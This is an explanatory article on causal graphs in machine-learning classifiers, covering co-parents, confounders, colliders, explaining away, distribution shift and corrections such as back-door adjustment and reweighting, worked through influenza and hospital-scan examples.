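# Causal graphs with parents and co-parents in machine-learning classifiers

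## What are parents, co-parents and confounders of a label?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a case based on other facts about it, called inputs. It may mark an email as spam based on its words, or a patient as ill based on symptoms and history. Most machine-learning classifiers learn from examples. Training searches for the combination of inputs that best predicts the label, regardless of why they correlate with it. It therefore treats a risk factor that causes a disease, a symptom of the disease, and a second illness with the same symptom as the same kind of input. A causal graph distinguishes them by showing how the data came about, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Researchers use these graphs to work out which correlations should still hold when a classifier is used in a new hospital or a new season.

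### Arrows and mechanisms

The usual kind is the directed acyclic graph. "Directed" refers to the arrows, and "acyclic" means that no route along them leads back to its starting point, so that nothing causes itself. Consider a patient who may have influenza. Let Y, the label, be whether the patient has it. Let A be recent exposure to an infected person, X a cough and C a pollen allergy. Exposure can lead to influenza, and both influenza and the allergy can produce a cough:

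A → Y → X ← C

The letters and roles follow *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020), which presents a classifier designed around this graph. Exposure is a parent of influenza, and the cough is a child of influenza. The allergy is a co-parent because it shares a child, the cough, with influenza, and no arrow joins the allergy to influenza.

An arrow from one variable to another means that forcing the first to different values, while all else stays constant, should change the likelihood of the second (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*). A missing arrow is a stronger assumption because it rules out any direct effect, whereas the graph would still be right if the effect of allergy on cough turned out to be very weak. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*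 (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) also places the assumptions in the missing arrows. The influenza graph has four variables, which form six pairs, but only three arrows, so it rests on three such assumptions: exposure and allergy have no direct link, allergy does not affect the chance of influenza, and exposure leads to a cough only through influenza.

Every variable also has a mechanism, the rule by which it arises from its parents. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) write a mechanism as a function of the parents and a noise term. The noise stands for everything the graph leaves out, such as whatever keeps some people with influenza from coughing. Because of the noise, the mechanism can also be written as a conditional distribution, here p(x|y,c), the probability of a cough for each combination of influenza and allergy. The mechanism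 of a variable without parents is its unconditional distribution, such as p(a), which describes how common exposure is.

The rules of probability always allow one to write the joint distribution of the four variables as

p(a) p(c|a) p(y|a,c) p(x|a,y,c)

whatever causes what. The three missing arrows shorten it. Without a link between exposure and allergy, p(c|a) becomes p(c). Without an arrow from allergy to influenza, p(y|a,c) becomes p(y|a), and without one from exposure to cough the last factor loses its a. What remains is a product of mechanisms, one for each variable:

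p(a) p(c) p(y|a) p(x|y,c)

This step depends on the causal Markov assumption, that a variable is independent of everything except its descendants once its parents are known. The assumption holds if the noise terms are independent, which in practice means that no common cause is missing from the graph. Season is a likely missing cause here. Influenza peaks in winter and pollen in spring, so exposure and allergic symptoms would probably be correlated over a whole year. The graph would then need a node for season, or the data would have to come from a single month.

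### How a parent becomes a confounder

An arrow from A to X means that exposure can cause a cough even in a patient who never catches influenza. For example, someone with influenza may also carry a cold virus and pass that on. With this arrow, the last mechanism becomes p(x|a,y,c). Exposure is still a parent of influenza, but it is now also a confounder, meaning a common cause of the label and an input. A confounder makes the two correlated even if neither causes the other.

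If influenza never caused coughing, the two would be uncorrelated in the first graph, but in the second they would still tend to occur in the same patients because exposure causes both. When influenza does cause coughing, the correlation in the second graph comes from both this effect and the shared exposure, so the raw figures overstate how much coughing influenza causes.

A standard example is the correlation between storks and human births in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Schölkopf and colleagues note that we cannot tell which of the three graphs is right from observations of these two variables alone. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) gives a more practical example involving low-cost air-quality sensors. Weather affects both the concentration of a pollutant, which is the quantity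 to predict, and how the sensor responds to a given concentration. Weather therefore has the same position as A after the extra arrow is added, and a model that treated it as only a co-parent, like the allergy, would have the wrong graph.

### Confounder, co-parent and collider

People often confuse colliders and co-parents, partly because both terms concern a variable with links to two others. A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, such as the cough, which has arrows from influenza and the allergy. A co-parent is the variable at the other end of that path from the label, so if influenza is the label, the allergy is its co-parent. Both terms describe a variable's position relative to others, so the same variable can be a collider on one path and something else on another.

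*Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant, 2025) explains the difference using paths. A path is open if it transmits an association and closed if it does not. Conditioning on a variable, by comparing only cases with the same value or by adjusting for it in a regression, can open a closed path or close an open one.

| Path in the influenza graph | Role of the middle variable | Before conditioning on it | After conditioning on it |
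|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y → X | Mediator | Open | Closed |
| Y ← A → X (with the added arrow) | Confounder | Open | Closed |
| Y → X ← C | Collider | Closed | Open |

Allergy and influenza are unrelated among patients as a whole but correlated among patients who cough, because finding one cause of the cough lowers the probability of the other. This effect is called explaining away.

Franklin and colleagues give a medical example that includes both a confounder and a collider. Smoking is a confounder of obesity and cardiovascular disease because it affects both body weight and the heart. Heart failure is a collider because obesity and cardiovascular disease each raise the risk of it. A study confined to people with heart failure therefore conditions on a collider, which distorts the relation between obesity and cardiovascular disease. This distortion may partly explain the "obesity paradox",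 the finding that obese patients with certain diseases die less often than expected, although how much it explains is disputed.

An older rule of thumb defines a confounder as an independent risk factor for the outcome that is related to the exposure but is not an effect of it and does not lie on the pathway between exposure and outcome. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* warns that a common effect of the exposure and outcome can appear to pass this test. For example, both smoking and pre-eclampsia can lead to kidney disease, so kidney disease correlates with both, but the correlations alone don't show whether it is a cause or an effect.

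The usual advice in epidemiology is to adjust for confounders but not for colliders, because the aim is to measure the effect of one variable on another. A classifier is used to predict a label, and one that ignored the cough to avoid collider bias would discard its best evidence of influenza. The correlation between allergy and influenza among coughing patients is real, and a classifier with both cough and allergy as inputs can use it.

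### Why the co-parent belongs to the Markov blanket

Suppose a clinic's records also include the patient's job, the local pollen count, and whether the patient bought cough syrup. Job affects exposure (teachers meet more infected people), the pollen count affects the allergy, and the cough affects the purchase. Once exposure, cough and allergy are known, the job, pollen count and purchase add no information about influenza.

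The set {A, X, C} is the Markov blanket of Y. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring graphs from data, defines a variable's Markov blanket as the smallest set of variables that makes the variable independent of all the rest. The blanket consists of the variable's parents, its children and the children's other parents, which the survey calls "spouses".

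The set includes co-parents as well as parents and children, even though the allergy alone carries no information about influenza. If only exposure and cough are known, knowing about the cough opens the path Y → X ← C. The allergy then carries information about influenza, and so does the pollen count, which is linked to the cough through the allergy. Once the allergy is also known, the pollen count adds no further information. The factorisation leads to the same set. Only two of its factors contain y, p(y|a) and p(x|y,c), and their other variables are A, X and C. A factor without y has the same value whether or not the patient has influenza, so it does not affect the probability of influenza given the other variables.

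The allergy belongs in the set only because of the cough. If a patient's record includes neither a cough nor any consequence of one, knowing about the allergy would not help. This reasoning also assumes that the mechanisms are fixed. If some of them change, a classifier may do better with the stable blanket, a smaller set whose relation to the label stays the same under those changes (Xiang, 2026, *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*).

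### Interventions and changed mechanisms

An intervention sets a variable or changes its mechanism, and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. A drug that stopped all coughing would be a hard intervention on X, because it would fix the value of X and cut the arrows into it. Influenza would be as common as before. The absence of a cough is normally evidence against influenza, but it would not be in a patient who had taken the drug. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with open umbrellas, which are a sign of rain, although closing them does not stop it. A soft intervention changes a mechanism without fixing the variable. For example, a vaccine that lowers the chance of influenza after exposure changes p(y|a).

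The definition rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that changing one mechanism does not change the others and that knowing one gives no information about the others. Variables can still be strongly dependent when their mechanisms are independent, as with influenza and cough. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the principle with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the countries, but the rule by which altitude determines average temperature should be nearly the same in both. In a model that instead predicts altitude from temperature, both the distribution of temperatures and the prediction rule would differ between the countries.

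Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a classifier is used on. In causal terms, it means that at least one mechanism has changed. Choi uses a formal version of this idea, which lists the mechanisms that may change and assumes that source and target data share all the others. In the graph, a node E represents the environment, such as the hospital or the year, and has an arrow to each variable whose mechanism differs between environments. Butler and colleagues treat E as an index with no probability distribution, since asking how probable "before COVID-19" is would seldom be useful.

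In pollen season, E points at C and p(c) rises, so the clinic sees more coughing even though p(x|y,c) is the same as in winter. We therefore can't tell which mechanism changed just from seeing that the inputs changed, and the remedy depends on the mechanism. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Its developers try importance weighting, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients, but it hardly helps. The hospitals use different monitors, so the mechanism from illness to reading has changed, and the remedy is to calibrate the equipment.

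How often mechanisms change one at a time is an empirical question. Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize that small shifts usually affect only a few mechanisms, while Butler and colleagues say that shifts in healthcare more often alter several distributions together. These views can be compatible, because a change in one mechanism can alter many distributions. If there is an arrow from A to X, for example, an epidemic that changes only p(a) also changes how common influenza is, how common coughs are, and how probable influenza is in a patient with a cough.

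### Predicting effects from causes and causes from effects

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguished two directions of prediction. Predicting influenza from exposure follows the causal arrow, and the classifier must learn p(y|a), which is itself a mechanism. Predicting influenza from a cough is anticausal because it goes against the arrow. Anticausal prediction is very common in machine learning, though it may seem unnatural. The paper's example is handwritten digit recognition, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the hand movement that produces the image, so the label causes the input.

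For an anticausal task, the classifier needs p(y|x), which combines p(x|y), the way the label produces the input, with p(y), the frequency of each label. This means p(y|x) is not itself a mechanism, and it changes when the label frequencies change, even if every 7 looks the same as before. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes the same difficulty for sentiment classification, where the writer's opinion produces the words. Medicine has both causal and anticausal tasks. Diagnosis can work backwards from symptoms, but a forecast of future illness cannot, because the illness has not yet had any effects.

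*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) compares subgroups of a population and names common shifts between them according to the causal direction between inputs and label. When the inputs cause the label, a change in the inputs' distribution is called covariate shift, and a change in the rule from inputs to label is called outcome shift. When the label causes the inputs, a change in the label's frequency is called label shift, and a change in the distribution of inputs for a given label is called presentation shift.

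In the 2012 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues also derived a testable prediction from the independence of mechanisms. Unlabelled data give a better estimate of how the inputs are distributed. If the inputs cause the label (the causal direction), that distribution contains no information about the mechanism from input to label, so the extra data should be useless. If the label causes the inputs (the anticausal direction), they may help. The team checked this against published results for methods that predict a number. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal data sets (p = 0.016), but usually brought little gain on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The team classified the data sets by its own judgement, and nine is a small number from which to conclude that an effect is absent, so the evidence for a gain in the anticausal cases is stronger than the evidence for no gain in the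 causal ones.

The influenza classifier predicts from a cause of influenza, exposure, and an effect, the cough. It also uses allergy, which is another cause of the cough. Von Kügelgen and colleagues studied classifiers that use both causes and effects, with risk factors and symptoms as their example. They group parents and co-parents together as causes, and conclude that unlabelled records can help only through the distribution of the effects given those causes. For the influenza graph this is p(x|a,c), how often people cough at each combination of exposure and allergy.

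## How does a co-parent help a classifier weigh rival explanations?

A cough is stronger evidence of influenza when the patient was unlikely to cough without it. A pollen allergy makes a cough likely even without influenza, so a cough is weaker evidence in an allergic patient. The graph A → Y → X ← C gives an exact rule for how much weaker the evidence is.

### The posterior formula

Bayes' rule takes the joint probability, p(a) p(c) p(y|a) p(x|y,c), for one value of y and divides it by the sum over all values of y. Since p(a) and p(c) multiply every term, they cancel:

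p(y|a,x,c) = p(y|a) p(x|y,c) / Σ_y′ p(y′|a) p(x|y′,c)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so a shorter form is enough for most purposes:

p(y|a,x,c) ∝ p(y|a) p(x|y,c)

The factor p(y|a) is the probability of influenza given exposure alone. The factor p(x|y,c) is the probability of the observed cough, or its absence, given the allergy and whether the patient has influenza. With a yes-or-no label, the formula is easiest to read as odds. Exposure sets the starting odds, p(Y=1|a)/p(Y=0|a). The cough then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, p(x|Y=1,c)/p(x|Y=0,c). The allergy appears only in that ratio, so it can only change how much the cough counts.

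### A cough with two possible causes

Suppose that p(Y=1|a) = 0.10 for patients with a certain level of exposure, and that coughs occur with these illustrative probabilities:

| | No allergy | Allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Cough without influenza | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Cough with influenza | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio of a cough | 16 | 1.36 |
| Influenza, given a cough | 0.64 | 0.13 |

For a coughing patient without an allergy, multiplying the prior probability by the probability of a cough gives 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for influenza and 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for no influenza. The probability of influenza is therefore 0.08/0.125 = 0.64. With an allergy, the products are 0.095 and 0.63, and the probability of influenza is only 0.13.

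The drop from 0.64 to 0.13 is explaining away, which Pearl (1988) treated under the heading of multiple causes in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. The allergy lowers the probability of influenza by making the cough weaker evidence for it, and is not in itself evidence against influenza. The cough is still weak evidence, so 0.13 is slightly above the 0.10 that held before the cough was considered. Exposure still matters. If closer contact raised p(Y=1|a) to 0.30, the two probabilities would be 0.87 and 0.37.

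Among patients who don't cough, the probability of influenza is about 0.02 with or without an allergy. The allergy therefore matters a great deal for patients who cough and hardly at all for those who don't. A logistic regression, which adds up one fixed weight per input, cannot reproduce this difference unless its designer supplies the product of cough and allergy as an extra input. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) recommends adding such products wherever inputs may be interdependent.

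Indirect evidence about the co-parent works in the same way. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) describes a man called Harry who starts sneezing in an acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or a cat may have set off an allergy. Given the sneezing alone, the probability of a cold is 0.52. Paw prints on the furniture suggest a cat, which lowers the probability of a cold to 0.27. Harry then hears a small dog bark. The dog explains the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely and the probability of a cold rises to 0.44.

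Most of the people to whom Henrion and Druzdzel gave this problem got the directions right, but the size of the adjustment is harder to judge. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, review several decades of experiments and conclude that people often explain away, but typically by less than Bayes' rule requires. A doctor's direct estimate for an allergic patient with a cough may therefore be too high. It is probably safer to ask the doctor how often each kind of patient coughs and use the formula to combine the answers. Most of the language models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) explained away more strongly than people did.

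### When the record omits the allergy

A classifier that doesn't observe C has to average over it. The probability of a cough given influenza status becomes p(x|y) = Σ_c p(c) p(x|y,c), so p(c), which cancels when C is observed, now affects the result. If 10% of patients have allergies, the probability of a cough is 0.815 with influenza and 0.115 without, and the probability that a coughing patient has influenza is 0.44. If 60% have allergies, the cough probabilities rise to 0.89 and 0.44, and the probability of influenza falls to 0.18.

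Suppose a classifier learned from winter records, when p(c) was 10%, and is still in use when the pollen season raises p(c) to 60% and nothing else changes. Out of 1,000 patients in spring, 485 cough, and 89 of those have influenza. The classifier still gives each coughing patient a 0.44 probability of influenza, so it predicts 214 cases.

With the allergy as an input, the correct probabilities in both seasons are 0.64 for coughing patients without an allergy and 0.13 for those with one. Of the 485 coughing patients, 50 have no allergy and 435 have one, so the forecast is 32 + 57 = 89 cases, which is correct. The classifier still can't identify those 89 patients, because most of them are in the allergic group, where each patient has a probability of only 0.13. To find them, a clinic would need another symptom that pollen does not cause, such as a fever.

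Zhang and colleagues argue that if a classifier has learned p(x|y,c) perfectly, changes in the distribution of C cannot harm it, because the formula does not contain p(c). They add that ordinary discriminative networks, which map A, X and C straight to Y, fail to use this stable mechanism. In principle, that contrast is too sharp, because the target p(y|a,x,c) is the same function for both kinds of classifier. A discriminative classifier given all three inputs and plenty of examples of every combination would also arrive at 0.64 and 0.13. But some combinations may be rare. Among 1,000 winter patients, only about ten would have both influenza and an allergy, too few for either kind of classifier to learn much about such patients.

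### Why filters discard a useful input

Developers with many candidate inputs often begin with a filter, which scores each input by its own relation to the label and drops those with low scores. The allergy carries no information about influenza on its own, so it would score zero whether the filter used correlation or mutual information, which detects any form of dependence.

Guyon and Elisseeff use a constructed example to warn that a variable can be useless alone but helpful alongside another. One of their two variables has the same distribution in both classes, yet the pair separates the classes better than the informative variable does by itself.

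A co-parent helps a classifier most when the parents leave the label in doubt, so a filter loses most in those cases. In *LUCAS and LUCAP*, a pair of artificial data sets about lung cancer, allergy is a co-parent of the disease because both cause coughing. The invented probabilities in these data sets imply that a coughing non-smoker without the genetic risk factor has lung cancer with probability 0.63 if not allergic and 0.32 if allergic. For a coughing smoker with the risk factor, the probability exceeds 0.99 either way.

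With continuous measurements, a classifier can use a co-parent to remove noise. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. But a reading of 135 almost proves the disease after a breakfast of 20 units, when a healthy patient would average 93, and almost rules it out after 120 units, when a healthy patient would average 133. Variation in breakfasts adds as much spread to the readings as the random noise does, and a classifier that knows the carbohydrate intake can subtract its effect.

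The same example shows that a co-parent's importance score is easy to misread. Shapley values, a common kind of score, average the change in a prediction when an input is added to various sets of the other inputs. For carbohydrate they are negative, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that many popular scoring methods give weight to such variables, known as suppressors, although they have no association with the label. Martin and Haufe's alternative treats the other inputs as if someone had set them by intervention. This cuts the arrow from breakfast to glucose, and the score for carbohydrate falls to zero. Zero is right for someone who wants to know what bears on the risk of diabetes, but it is a poor reason to stop recording breakfast, because the classifier needs that input to interpret the glucose reading.

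### Selecting cases by their symptoms

Using the cough to select patients, rather than as an input, can create a misleading association. If a clinic records only patients who cough, then in winter 64% of the recorded patients without an allergy have influenza, compared with 13% of those with one. An analyst who overlooked the selection might conclude that allergies protect against influenza, and a filter would now rank the allergy highly.

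This is Berkson's bias, collider bias that comes from how cases entered the sample, as in the studies confined to people with heart failure. Partial selection can also cause it. If every coughing patient visits the clinic but only a tenth of the others do, influenza affects 39% of the visitors without an allergy and 13% of those with one.

Whether this harms a classifier depends on where it is used. The records of coughing patients give the correct p(y|a,x,c) for other coughing patients, so there is no problem if the classifier is used only in the clinic. But if an employer used it to screen all staff, its predictions would be wrong. Every patient in the training data had a cough, so the classifier could not learn how the cough affects the prediction and relies on the allergy. At this level of exposure, it would assign a probability of 0.64 to people without an allergy and 0.13 to people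 with one, when the true probability for both groups is 0.10.

A developer who builds the classifier from its separate factors could also easily count the cough twice, by using the 44% influenza rate in the clinic's records as p(y|a) and taking the cough probabilities from a medical study. The cough already affected which patients are in the records, and the likelihood ratio would count it again. For coughing patients, the formula would then return 0.93 without an allergy and 0.52 with one, instead of 0.64 and 0.13.

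### When explaining away weakens or reverses

Finding one cause does not always make the other less likely. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, identified the property that settles the direction, which they called product synergy. Henrion and Druzdzel state the condition for two yes-or-no causes that are independent until someone observes their effect. Explaining away occurs if and only if

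p(x|Y=1,C=1) p(x|Y=0,C=0) < p(x|Y=1,C=0) p(x|Y=0,C=1)

In the influenza example, the left side is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the right side is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. Ambuehl and colleagues give an equivalent condition in terms of likelihood ratios. Influenza must raise the chance of a cough by a smaller factor in patients with an allergy than in patients without one. Here the factors are 1.36 with an allergy and 16 without.

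The closer the two factors are, the weaker the effect. If an allergy alone caused a cough in only 10% of patients, and both conditions together in 81%, the factor for allergic patients would be 8.1. Learning of the allergy would then lower the probability of influenza from 0.64 to 0.47. If influenza made a cough six times as likely in everyone, learning of the allergy would not change the probability of influenza in a coughing patient.

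The direction reverses when the effect needs both causes, so finding one makes the other more likely. In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, smoke comes from a fire that needs both flammable material and an ignition source. Suppose smoke appears with probability 0.90 when both are present and 0.05 otherwise, and an ignition source is present with probability 0.10. Given smoke, the probability of an ignition source stays at 0.10 if there is no flammable material and rises to 0.67 if there is.

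Druzdzel and Henrion (1993) found in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* that an unrecorded third cause can also reverse the direction. In their example, when the third cause is present, the effect has probability 0.99 with both of the other causes, 0.80 with only one and 0.60 with neither. When it is absent, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.20 and 0. Explaining away holds in each situation. But if the third cause is present half the time and nobody records it, the averages are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.30. Now 0.99 × 0.30 is greater than 0.50 × 0.50, so finding one cause makes the other more likely.

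Druzdzel and Henrion prove that this cannot happen under a "noisy-OR", a common model in which each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect. The influenza figures nearly fit this model, which would give a 0.94 chance of a cough with both conditions instead of 0.95. The model is convenient because it needs only one number per cause and one for everything else, but it builds explaining away into the classifier before training. In the smoke example, a classifier using a noisy-OR would lower the probability of an ignition source after finding flammable material, however many fires were in the training data.

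## How does a confounder mislead a classifier, and what can correct it?

Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each supply half of the scans for training a classifier that detects a disease. At North 40% of patients have the disease, and at South 10%. North's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. The mark neither causes the disease nor results from it, but a classifier that uses only the mark will predict a 40% chance of disease for marked scans and 10% for unmarked ones, which matches the training data. Then North starts screening healthy people, South opens a specialist ward, and both rates become 25%. The classifier's predictions are now off by 15 percentage points at each hospital.

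The hospital is the confounder. This section calls it Z, as most papers on the problem do, because a confounder of this kind need not be a direct parent of the label. The mechanism that changed is p(y|z), the rate of disease at each hospital. The scanners work as before, and the disease looks the same on a scan. Landeiro and Culotta call this change a confounding shift.

If the rates had stayed at 40% and 10%, the mark would have been useful, and a classifier that ignored it and predicted 0.25 for everyone would have been off by 15 points. Every correction below protects against a change in p(y|z) but loses some accuracy if p(y|z) stays the same.

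### How the mark gets its weight

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, separate two ingredients of the error. For an input m, such as the mark, whose only link to the label runs through Z,

p(y|m) = Σ_z p(y|z) p(z|m)

The factor p(z|m) describes how well the mark identifies the hospital, and p(y|z) is the hospital's disease rate. After the shift, the mark identifies the hospital just as well, but the classifier combines this with outdated disease rates.

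If the mark were less reliable, appearing on 90% of North's scans and 10% of South's, the prediction for a marked scan would be 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.37, and for an unmarked scan 0.13. The gap of 0.24 is the difference in disease rates, 0.30, times the 0.80 by which the mark raises the probability that a scan came from North. *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) derives the same kind of product for linear regression, where it is known as omitted-variable bias. A confounder therefore does little harm if it is only weakly related to either the label or the inputs.

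When the inputs are images or text, the confounder is often strongly related to them. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks learned to identify which data set an image came from with high accuracy. In clinical notes, a classifier could identify the site from an abbreviation used only there.

### Back-door adjustment

An ordinary prediction can be written with the confounder spelled out:

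p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z|x)

Back-door adjustment, which Pearl developed for estimating causal effects, replaces p(z|x) with p(z):

Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z)

The scan then no longer counts as evidence about the hospital. With the less reliable mark, p(y|m,z) is 0.40 at North and 0.10 at South, whether or not the mark is present. Each hospital has half the patients, so the adjusted prediction is 0.25 for both marked and unmarked scans.

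Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, applied this formula to text classification. They fit a logistic regression to the words of each text plus the confounder. For a new text, whose confounder they did not know, they computed the prediction for each possible value of the confounder and averaged the predictions, weighting each by how common that value was in the training data.

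The method lacks the data it needs when x determines z, as with the original mark, which appears on all of North's scans and none of South's. The formula requires the disease rate among South patients with a marked scan, and there are no such patients. A logistic regression will still return a number, but the mark and the hospital are identical inputs in every training case, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. Training normally adds a penalty on squared weights, which divides the sum equally between two identical inputs. If the penalty has no other appreciable effect, the adjusted predictions are 0.31 for marked scans and 0.16 for unmarked ones, so the adjustment removes only about half of the error.

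In a stronger version, Landeiro and Culotta code the confounder as 10 instead of 1. The hospital then has the same effect with a tenth of the weight, so the penalty is smaller when the weight is on the hospital rather than the mark, and in this example both predictions become 0.25. This is the right answer, but it results from the designer's choice of coding, since a model with all its weight on the mark would fit the training data equally well.

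The main test was to predict whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. The training and test sets, drawn from 6,000 users, varied the share of New Yorkers among men from 10% to 90% while keeping the overall shares of men and New Yorkers fixed. In one setting, the adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. When the link between gender and city was the same in training and test data, the stronger version of the adjustment lowered accuracy by about two points at most. The gain came from reducing the weights of words typical of men or women almost to zero, while words typical of a city kept most of their weight.

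Landeiro and Culotta rightly disclaim any causal reading of their formula. It would measure the effect of setting x if the arrow ran from x to y, but here the arrow runs from y to x, since using a word does not make someone a New Yorker. When the label causes the input, the adjusted figure is not the correct probability after the shift either. Suppose the scans also show a shadow in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, at both hospitals. Given a shadow, the probability of disease in the training data is 0.73 at North and 0.31 at South, and the adjustment averages these to 0.52. Once the disease rate is 25% at both hospitals, the correct probability by Bayes' rule is 0.57.

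Backdoor adjustment has a mixed record in practice. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023), a study of clinical notes from several institutions, it generally made classifiers more robust, but its effect varied with the text representation and the direction of the shift. Landeiro and Culotta also found confounders in their 2018 experiments for which adjusting lowered accuracy.

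### Reweighting and resampling

Another approach changes the training data so that the label and the confounder are independent in it. Each case gets the weight p(y)p(z)/p(y,z), which is the frequency its combination of label and hospital would have under independence, divided by its actual frequency. For 1,000 patients from the two hospitals:

| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
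| North, disease | 200 | 0.625 | 125 |
| North, no disease | 300 | 1.25 | 375 |
| South, disease | 50 | 2.5 | 125 |
| South, no disease | 450 | 0.83 | 375 |

After reweighting, both hospitals have a disease rate of 25%, so the mark carries no information about the disease, even though it still identifies the hospital perfectly. A scan with a shadow gets a predicted disease probability of 0.57 at either hospital, which is correct after the shift. Reweighting works even though back-door adjustment was undefined, because it requires only some patients with and without the disease at each hospital, not marked scans from South.

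Weighting makes the classifier depend heavily on a few cases. Fifty South patients represent 125, so any peculiarity of theirs counts two and a half times. Subsampling avoids large weights by discarding data. Landeiro and Culotta kept equal numbers of all four combinations, which in this example would leave 50 of each, or 200 patients out of 1,000. It would also raise the disease rate to 50%, so a clinic would have to correct the probabilities before using them.

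On the Twitter data, subsampling did as well as the stronger back-door adjustment when the shift was large. It did badly at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Only about 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing the four groups threw away most of the data, and accuracy was around ten points below that of the other methods.

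Reweighting can't correct for a combination of class and confounder that never occurs in the training data. Landeiro and Culotta had this problem when they predicted the party of speakers in the Canadian Parliament, where the confounder was whether the speaker's party was in government. In the 36th Parliament the Liberals governed, so party and government status coincided for every speaker. By the 39th the Conservatives governed, and the relation had reversed. With just five speakers from the 39th Parliament added to the training data, subsampling outperformed the other methods by five to fifteen points. Back-door adjustment overtook it once 58 were available. After a complete reversal, a few new examples may therefore be more useful than many old ones.

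### Penalties, and why the graph decides which one

A stricter aim is a classifier whose output would stay the same if only the confounder were different. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define this property in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if the confounder Z had been z and all else had been equal. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

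Developers can sometimes check this by editing inputs. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not alter the predicted sentiment of a review. But nobody has the scan that a North patient would have had at South, so developers usually cannot train directly on the definition. They can instead use ordinary data to test for an independence between the classifier's output and Z that every invariant classifier must satisfy. Veitch and colleagues proved that the causal graph determines which independence must hold.

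The first step in the argument is to divide the input into parts according to whether Z affects them. For example, when Z is the hospital, it affects the mark but not how the disease casts a shadow. An invariant classifier can use only the parts that Z does not affect, so its output must be independent of Z whenever those parts are. The remaining step is to find which paths connect those parts to Z.

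In the hospital example the label causes the input, and the path is

shadow ← disease ← hospital

This path is open. A shadow appears on 44% of North's scans and 26% of South's, but only because more of North's patients are ill. Conditioning on the disease closes the path, since at both hospitals 80% of patients with the disease have a shadow. The output should therefore be independent of the confounder among cases with the same label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The simpler constraint f(X) ⊥ Z would require the same spread of outputs at both hospitals, and a classifier that used the shadow as evidence of disease would violate it.

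When the input causes the label, the result can be the opposite. Veitch and colleagues use the example of predicting whether shoppers will mark a product review as helpful. The shoppers read the text first, so the text causes the label. The sentiment of the review is Z, and the type of product is a common cause of sentiment and votes, because, say, books attract both kinder reviews and more generous voters. The path from writing quality to sentiment is

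quality → votes ← product type → sentiment

The label is now a collider, which closes the path, so an invariant classifier must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z. Conditioning on the label would open the path through explaining away. For example, a badly written review with many votes is more likely to be of a book, and therefore more likely to be positive. An invariant classifier would then violate f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

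The source of the correlation matters as well as the direction of the arrow. Suppose that sentiment and votes are correlated only because a website selected which reviews to keep on the basis of both. Selection then conditions on a common effect:

quality → votes → selected ← sentiment

Votes are no longer a collider on this path, so conditioning on them closes it. The constraint is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided sentiment doesn't influence the votes in any other way. A developer has to know how the data were generated before choosing a constraint, because the wrong one can leave the problem in place or discard good evidence.

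Both constraints are familiar from work on fairness. If Z is sex or race, f(X) ⊥ Z is demographic parity and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is equalized odds. Pfohl and colleagues examined when the most accurate classifier already satisfies equalized odds. Among the shifts they studied, the causal structure guarantees this only under label shift, and only if the classifier does not use the group as an input. A classifier given only the shadow would meet these conditions, but if the scan also contains the mark, the mark reveals the group, so enforcing equalized odds lowers accuracy on data like the training data.

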